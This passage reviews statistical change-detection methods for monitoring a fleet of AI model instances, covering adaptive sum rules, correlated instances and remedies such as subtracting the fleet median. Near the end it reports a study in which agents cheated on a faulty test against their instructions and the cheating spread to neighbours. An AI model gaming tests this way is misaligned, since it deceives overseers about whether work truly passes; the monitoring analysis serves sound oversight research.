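Order thresholding adds the $r$ largest statistics, with $r$ fixed in advance. Cao and Zhang (2024), in *An Adaptive Approach for Online Monitoring of Large Scale Data Streams*, instead choose $r$ from the data at every reading. They use $e^{-W}$ as an upper bound on each stream's p-value and apply a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but only to decide how many statistics to add. The rule still controls the ARL and gives no guarantee about false discoveries.

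Write $W^{[r]}$ for the $r$-th largest local statistic. The number to add is the first $r$ at which the statistic fails to exceed its level,

$$R = \min\left\{ r : W^{[r]} \le \log\frac{K}{\alpha r} \right\},$$

or $K$ if none fails, and the rule raises an alarm when $W^{[1]} + \cdots + W^{[R]}$ reaches a threshold. For $K = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first three levels are 6.91, 6.21 and 5.81. Suppose the largest statistics are 7.4, 6.5, 5.2 and 4.0. The first two exceed their levels and the third does not, so $R = 3$ and the total is 19.1. The total includes the statistic that failed. In a quiet hour the largest statistic is usually below 6.91, and the rule then works like MAX.

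Cao and Zhang prove that, under suitable conditions on $\alpha$, the average number of statistics in the total is close to 1 before a change and close to $m + 1$ long after a change in $m$ streams. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.1$, the average was 6.3 with five changed streams and 11.6 with ten. But these figures are from the 200th reading, when the changed CUSUMs have climbed to about 100 each. An alarm should come after 10 or 20 readings, when those CUSUMs are still around 5 to 10.

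Their main comparison uses the familiar setting of 100 streams, a shift of 1 and a stated ARL of 5,000. The delays are in readings:

| Rule | Threshold | 1 changed | 3 changed | 5 changed | 10 changed | 20 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 12.43 | 24.5 | 10.4 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 17.8 | 32.2 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 8 | 6 |
| Adaptive, simulated p-values, α = 0.1 | 17.2 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
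| Top 5 | 29.55 | 29.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 6.3 |

The large apparent improvement in the first row comes with a threshold that is almost certainly too low for an ARL of 5,000. Once the largest statistic exceeds 6.91, the rule adds at least the second largest. Among 100 unchanged streams, five or six are above 2.3 in a typical hour, so the second largest nearly always is too. The total therefore reaches 12.43 once the largest reaches about 10.1. A MAX rule with a threshold of about 10.1 has an ARL of only about 1,600, and the adaptive rule's ARL is probably a few hundred, because the second largest statistic is often well above 2.3.

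The reported precision is odd as well. With ten changed streams, the average delay over 2,500 runs is exactly 8, with a standard error of zero to two decimals. For the standard error to be that small, nearly every run would have to take the same number of readings. The standard error for MAX in the same column is 0.05.

At a threshold of 12.43, the rule also adapts little to the number of changed streams. A third statistic can enter the total only if the first two exceed 6.91 and 6.21, and those two already add up to more than 13, which is above the threshold. The alarm therefore never depends on more than two streams, however many have changed.

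The version with simulated p-values has more typical standard errors when few streams change, and its delays are close to those of soft thresholding at $\log 100$ when up to five streams change. Cao and Zhang compared their rule only with soft thresholding at $\log 10$, which is slower when only one stream changes.

In a case study on real data, Cao and Zhang monitored 512 features of a metal-forming process with five kinds of fault. They set the thresholds by resampling normal data, so the doubt about the simulated thresholds does not apply here. The adaptive rule needed 5.0 readings to detect the hardest fault, compared with 5.6 for a fixed top-8 or top-10 rule and about 6 for MAX and the plain sum. For the other faults, the differences were small or zero. The adaptive rule is reasonable and takes little compute, but Cao and Zhang leave its false alarm rate and worst-case delay to future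 work, and an operator should calibrate the threshold independently. For now, two parallel censoring levels look safer.

### Learning the sparsity from the data

Halme and Koivunen wrote in April 2026 that finding a principled way to combine a sparse and a dense method was a topic for future research. Two months later, Halme, Poor and Koivunen proposed such a combination in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026). Their rule predicts the next reading of all the streams using two families of predictors. One family assumes that most streams have not changed, and the other assumes that all of them have. Each family has seven predictors, which use the last 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 readings, making 14 in all.

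The rule averages the 14 predicted densities with weights $\pi_j$ and puts the result into an ordinary CUSUM:

$$S_n = \max(0,\, S_{n-1}) + \log \frac{\sum_j \pi_j\, \hat p_j(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}.$$

Predictors that have recently done well get more weight. The weights and predictions use only earlier readings, so a threshold of $\log\gamma$ again guarantees an ARL of $\gamma$. The sparse and dense versions don't need separate false alarm budgets. While the statistic is low, the rule keeps redistributing much of the weight evenly. Otherwise the longest windows would dominate during months of normal running and slow the response to a change.

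Halme and colleagues tested the method on 100 streams with an ARL of 5,000, holding the total size of the change fixed. When few streams changed, its delay was close to those of the Xie-Siegmund rule and Chan's score. When 50 or 100 changed, it was faster than both, and also faster than OCD, which uses several thresholds of its own. A simpler version, which plugged in average readings and lacked the separate sparse and dense assumptions, was much slower throughout. Because that version differed in both ways, the comparison does not show how much each improvement contributed.

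They did not include SUM-shrinkage. Their rule also needs the raw scores from all instances in one place. It assumes that the affected streams change together, but the Claude Code faults began weeks apart and reached different users.

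## Whether instances vary independently

The alarm thresholds for SUM-shrinkage all assume that instances vary independently. Copies of the same model may instead vary together, because they may answer the same test prompts, be scored by the same automated judge and slow down under the same traffic. *Adaptive Change Point Monitoring for High-Dimensional Data* (2021) points out that Mei's sum of CUSUMs and later methods assume independent streams, and that this assumption may be wrong in practice. *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence* (2022) likewise says that most results are for independent streams.

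Dependence can cause three problems. Instances can share noise when nothing has changed, which produces false alarms. An outside cause, such as a new version of the judge, can move every score at once even though no model has changed. And a change in one instance can change others.

### Where the threshold relies on independence

SUM-shrinkage adds statistics on the log scale, which amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. If the ratios are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values. Liu and colleagues use this fact in their Chebyshev bound on the ARL. Let $H_k$ be the shrunken statistic of stream $k$ in normal running. Then for any $\theta > 0$,

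$$\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\theta\sum_{k=1}^{K} H_k\Big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\exp(\theta H_k),$$

and this equality can fail if the streams are dependent. The normal approximation relies on independence when it adds up the variances of the streams. The exact tail relies on it too, because it treats the number of streams above the censoring level as binomial. Only the average of the total is the same either way.

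Suppose that each shrunken statistic has variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the total is then

$$K\sigma^2\,\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big].$$

For 100 instances and soft thresholding at $b = \log 10$, the variance of one stream was 0.19, so the total has variance $19\,(1 + 99\rho)$. The normal approximation for independent streams gave a threshold of 25.4. The table shows what happens to it as the correlation rises, with rough delays for five changed instances:

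| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of exceeding 25.4 in a given hour | Threshold needed | Delay in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.36 | 0.0002 | 25.4 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 0.006 | 31.8 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 10.6 | 0.07 | 47.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.14 | 60.9 | 25 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the total exceeds the old threshold about one hour in seven. These hours come in runs because CUSUMs change slowly, but the first false alarm would still probably come within days instead of after seven months.

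These figures are rough. The total cannot be negative, and with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 14.4 it is far from normally distributed. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.14, but its upper tail is longer, so the threshold would need to be higher than 60.9. Real CUSUMs also exceed the censoring level less often than the bound allows. With that correction, the total would exceed the simulated threshold of 21.56 in about 7% of hours at a correlation of 0.1.

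Raw scores have to be more strongly correlated than this to have the same effect. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.1 between the raw scores becomes about 0.02 between the shrunken statistics, and 0.3 becomes about 0.1.

The MAX rule's guarantee still holds when instances are correlated within an hour, and the rule takes about 14 hours to detect five changed instances. SUM-shrinkage is therefore no longer faster than MAX once the shrunken statistics have a correlation of a few hundredths. A larger fleet makes this worse, because shared noise in the total grows with the number of instances, $K$, while independent noise grows only with $\sqrt{K}$. For 1,000 instances at a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 139, compared with 14 for independent instances.

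### Sources of shared noise in a fleet

Test prompts are the most obvious source of correlation between instances. If the operator draws a new set of prompts each hour and sends it to every instance, a hard set lowers all the scores together. If the choice of prompts accounts for 30% of the variance of a score, the scores of any two instances have a correlation of 0.3. A fixed set of prompts avoids this, because its difficulty is the same every hour and becomes part of the baseline.

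An automated judge adds shared noise if its standards vary from hour to hour, but not through random errors it makes separately on each answer.

Load is harder to control. Leshin and colleagues point out that load affects batching, which can change outputs even at temperature zero. The outputs of instances that are busy at the same hours will therefore tend to shift together.

Traffic also follows a daily cycle, so the scores of a single instance are correlated over time. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, warn that such correlation makes detectors designed for independent readings raise more false alarms or take longer to detect a change. Suppose each hour's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one, 0.09 with the one before that, and so on. Over many hours, the variance of a running total is then 1.86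 times as large as for independent scores. A CUSUM with a threshold of 6.67 would have an ARL of a few hundred hours instead of 5,000. Correlation over time affects the MAX rule as much as any other.

Fan and colleagues handle this dependence by modelling each reading as depending on the last few, and their detector's computation per reading grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. Dependence might also make the ARL an inappropriate measure of false alarms, as Mei shows in a 2008 paper cited by *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series* (2020).

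### Monitoring residuals

Liu and colleagues do not consider independence a severe restriction, because an operator can model the normal behaviour of the whole system and monitor how far the actual readings differ from the model's predictions (the residuals). For a fleet, the model could predict each score from the load, the hour of the day and the known difficulty of the prompts.

Residuals can still be strongly correlated. In *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data*, Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020) used regression to remove the effect of operating conditions from five sensor measurements on an industrial pump. Two of the residual series still had a correlation of 0.89, and the other three had correlations above 0.6 with one another. The data contained four known periods of poor operation. To make their method report exactly four periods, they had to multiply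 its theoretical penalty, which acts like a threshold, by 11, and three of the reported periods matched known ones.

A regression can also hide a real fault. If heavy load already made answers worse during the baseline period, its predictions will include that decline. The regression will not hide a sensitivity to load that first appears after the baseline period.

### Subtracting what the fleet has in common

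Shared noise is useful to an operator who can estimate it. Suppose the raw scores have a correlation of 0.3, because a common component makes up 30% of the variance of each one. Subtracting that component reduces the standard deviation of a score from 1 to 0.84, so a shift of 1 in a single instance becomes more visible. A shift in the whole fleet becomes much less visible, because it looks like the common component. The table gives the KL information per hour for a shift of 1:

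| Changed instances, out of 100 | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.3, known to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 18 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.6 |

So for sparse changes, sending the same prompts to every instance and subtracting their effect is better than giving each instance its own prompts. Separate prompts would make the scores independent but leave all the noise in them.

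Simulations by Tveten and colleagues show the same pattern, though their method searches recorded data rather than raising live alarms. In one test, each pair of 100 series had a correlation of 0.5, and three disturbances affected 1, 10 and 30 of the series. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect identification of the disturbed readings and about 0 for guessing. A method that ignored the correlation scored 0.00 because it needed a very high threshold to prevent false positives. It scored 0.52 on data transformed to remove the correlation. Tveten and colleagues' own method, which models the correlation approximately, scored 0.44.

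There was almost no difference between the methods when the uniform correlation was below 0.2. When all 100 series shifted by the same amount, the method that ignored the correlation was more powerful.

The transformation in that test, called whitening, multiplies each hour's scores by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which leaves them uncorrelated. Tveten and colleagues point out that whitening scrambles the pattern of affected series, hiding which ones changed. The scrambling is slight if every pair of instances has the same correlation. In a fleet of 100 with a correlation of 0.3, a shift of 1 in one instance becomes a shift of about 1.18 in that instance and −0.01 in each of the others. If all 100 instances shift by 1, each whitened score shifts by only 0.18. The scrambling can be worse when instances are correlated in clusters, for example by data centre. The operator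 would then also have to estimate up to 4,950 correlations.

Subtracting the fleet's median score has nearly the same effect and needs no covariance matrix. The median is safer than the mean because a few extreme scores hardly move it, but a change in most of the fleet does. If 60 of 100 instances shift by 1, the median rises by about 0.6. After subtraction, the 40 unchanged instances appear to have shifted by −0.6 and the changed ones by only 0.4, so a two-sided detector would be more likely to flag the unchanged ones. If the whole fleet shifts equally, subtracting the median removes the shift entirely.

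Leshin and colleagues' comparison of providers has this limitation too. They divide each provider's distance from the others by the median distance and say that the result is sensitive to individual outliers but not to uniform shifts. An update that reached the providers one at a time would appear as a series of spikes.

The operator can still detect the dense change by monitoring the fleet's average as an extra stream, but detection will be slow. If the scores are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a CUSUM detects a shift of 0.1 in every instance within about 13 hours. At a correlation of 0.3, the average has a standard deviation of 0.55, and detecting the same shift takes about nine days.

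*Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models* (2024) goes further and argues for treating all the streams as a single multivariate series, because methods that compute a separate statistic for each stream handle correlation between streams poorly. This approach loses the main convenience of SUM-shrinkage, which is that each instance needs only its own detector. For copies of one model, subtracting a common component before running the separate detectors is probably a good compromise.

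### Comparing with an unchanged copy

Subtracting the score of a reference copy that is never updated removes the effects of the prompts and the judge, but a change in all the other instances still shows. It removes the effect of load only if the copy is under the same load.

The difficulty is that the copy's own random errors enter every difference. If the operator subtracts the average of $m$ reference scores, each pair of instances has a correlation of

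$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With a single reference score, the correlation is 0.5, which is higher than the 0.3 the operator wanted to remove. Nine reference scores reduce it to 0.1, and 99 reduce it to 0.01. The reference copy therefore has to answer each prompt many times. Answering 99 times takes almost as much work as probing the whole fleet of 100 instances.

### Calibrating on past fleet data

The operator can also leave the shared noise in the scores and set a threshold that allows for it. To do this, the operator resamples months of normal fleet data in blocks, such as whole days, keeping all the instances together so that each block preserves the daily cycle and the correlation between instances. The operator then runs the detector on many resampled histories and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

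Tveten and colleagues recommend resampling from normal data in a similar way. They also describe a method that needs less computation, which picks the lowest threshold that would have raised a tolerable number of false alarms in the past data. Its accuracy depends more on the future resembling that period. Neither method can allow for events that the past data do not contain. If the judge changed only once in six months, resampling gives little information about the next change.

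The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Shared noise removed | A real change in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals of a baseline model | Whatever the model predicts | Remains, unless the model's inputs explain it |
| Whitening | Most of it, if the estimated correlations are right | Much smaller |
| Subtracting the fleet median | Nearly all noise that affects every instance equally | Disappears |
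| Subtracting an unchanged reference copy | Whatever the copy shares | Remains |
| Calibrating on blocks of past data | None | Remains, but has to pass a higher threshold |

Calibration is worth doing in every case, because no subtraction removes all the correlation. Used alone, it slows detection considerably, since raising the threshold from 25 to 61 more than doubles the delay for five changed instances. Subtracting the median first and tracking the fleet average as a separate stream should preserve most of the speed.

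### Guarantees that hold for dependent streams

Some rules don't need independence between instances at all. The e-d-BH rule, which names changed streams, is one of them. Its guarantee holds if each factor $L_t^{(k)}$ in an e-detector satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_t^{(k)} \,\big|\, \text{all readings from all streams before } t\big] \le 1$$

for as long as stream $k$ has not changed. Correlation between readings taken in the same hour does not violate this condition. A violation occurs when one stream's past helps to predict another stream's next reading.

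Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an extreme example with two streams, where the second always shows the first stream's next reading in advance. Someone who watches both can stop just before the first stream's statistic falls. The statistic's expected value when they stop can then exceed the limit, even though the statistic is valid for anyone who sees only the first stream.

A milder version could easily arise in a fleet. If the operator sends a fresh set of prompts to half the instances at nine o'clock and to the other half at ten, the operator can tell from the first half's scores how hard the prompts are before the second half answers them. Sending the prompts to all instances at once avoids the problem.

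Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe two kinds of factor that satisfy the condition. The first kind assumes normal readings with a known variance and a mean, given the past, of at most zero. The correlations between streams can be unknown and can change over time. Because the mean only has to stay at or below zero, an operator watching for increases could set zero at the highest score expected in any normal hour, though detection would be slower in the other hours. The second kind requires only that each normal reading be symmetric about zero, given the past, and includes the factor based on the sign of the score.

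One test used sign-based factors on 100 heavy-tailed streams that were either independent or had a correlation of 0.5. When no stream changed, e-d-BH was flagging a stream at reading 200 in about one of 1,500 runs in either case. When 20 streams changed, the false discovery rate stayed well below 5%.

The global rule that adds the e-detectors themselves has the same protection, because expected values add whether or not the streams are independent. SUM-shrinkage adds logarithms instead, which makes it faster but reliant on independence.

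The rule that probes one stream until its CUSUM returns to zero, then moves to the next, also keeps its false-alarm guarantee when streams are correlated. Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, prove that a threshold of $\log\gamma$ gives an ARL of at least $\gamma$ under any correlation between streams, as long as readings are independent over time. The threshold does not grow with $K$ because the rule follows only one statistic at a time. The rule is also asymptotically optimal among those that probe one stream at a time if all the changed streams shift by the same amount. If some shift by 1 and others by 0.5, its delay is at most four times the best possible.

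### A cause that moves every score

None of these guarantees helps when someone updates the judge. The update changes the distribution of every score, so an alarm is statistically correct even though every model behaves as before.

Even a small update can trigger a SUM-shrinkage alarm. If every score rises by 0.3, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 still drifts down by 0.2 an hour, so no single instance shows steadily growing evidence. But high CUSUM values become much more common. By a rough calculation, the shrunken total at $b = \log 10$ settles around 80 to 100, far above its threshold.

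A harmful update to the whole fleet could produce exactly the same scores as a new judge, so the operator needs another measurement to tell them apart. The operator could have the judge rescore a stored set of old answers every hour. The answers never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. This requires no new answers from the models. Subtracting the fleet median would remove the effect of the new judge, but it would also remove the effect of a harmful update.

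### Changes that spread

Instances can also affect one another directly. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes two incidents on 12 and 13 January 2026, which lasted about two hours in total. A configuration mismatch between servers made the load balancer distribute traffic unevenly, which overloaded some servers. The report covers errors and degraded service, not changes in what the model wrote, and does not mention the overload spreading further.

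The incident still shows how load connects servers that otherwise work separately. If an operator responds to an alarm by taking five instances out of service, their traffic goes to the other 95, which may change batch sizes and scores there too. The monitor could then raise further alarms caused by the operator's response.

AI agents that read one another's work are also connected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One agent in each network cheated by design in every round.

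On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the cheating did not carry over in these networks.

The experiments use one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat. The result also depends on the model. The networks used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5, tested in smaller teams, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Instances that serve separate users and share no files or memory cannot see each other's cheats.

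The agents cheated because of what they had read; their weights never changed. A fixed test prompt sent to each instance would leave out the shared record, so it would probably miss the cheating. The operator would have to score the agents' actual work instead.

SUM-type rules suit a spreading change fairly well, because each CUSUM allows for a different starting time. Suppose one of 100 instances shifts by 1 at hour 0, and the number of changed instances doubles every four hours. With soft thresholding at $\log 100$, the average total reaches the alarm threshold at around hour 18. By then 16 instances have changed, but only the first four contribute to the total, because the other 12 changed too recently to reach the censoring level. The MAX rule would not raise an alarm until about hour 22, when 32 instances have changed.

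The optimality theorem does not cover change times this far apart, but the delay after the alarm matters more in practice. If the change keeps spreading at the same rate, it reaches the whole fleet by hour 28, within the additional 11 hours that e-d-BH takes to identify the changed instances. An operator who suspects a spreading change should therefore cut the connection between instances first, for example by freezing the shared record.

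Instances that begin to copy one another may also become correlated before their average scores move. Chaudhuri and colleagues extend their rule to this case by probing two streams at a time and testing whether the pair has become correlated. A pair that goes from independent to a correlation of 0.5 supplies about 0.14 units of KL information an hour. The first-order delay is therefore about 59 hours, plus the time to find the right pair among 4,950. An operator who knows which agents read each other's work has far fewer pairs to check. The operator has to remove any noise that the whole fleet shares before testing, because it makes every pair look correlated.
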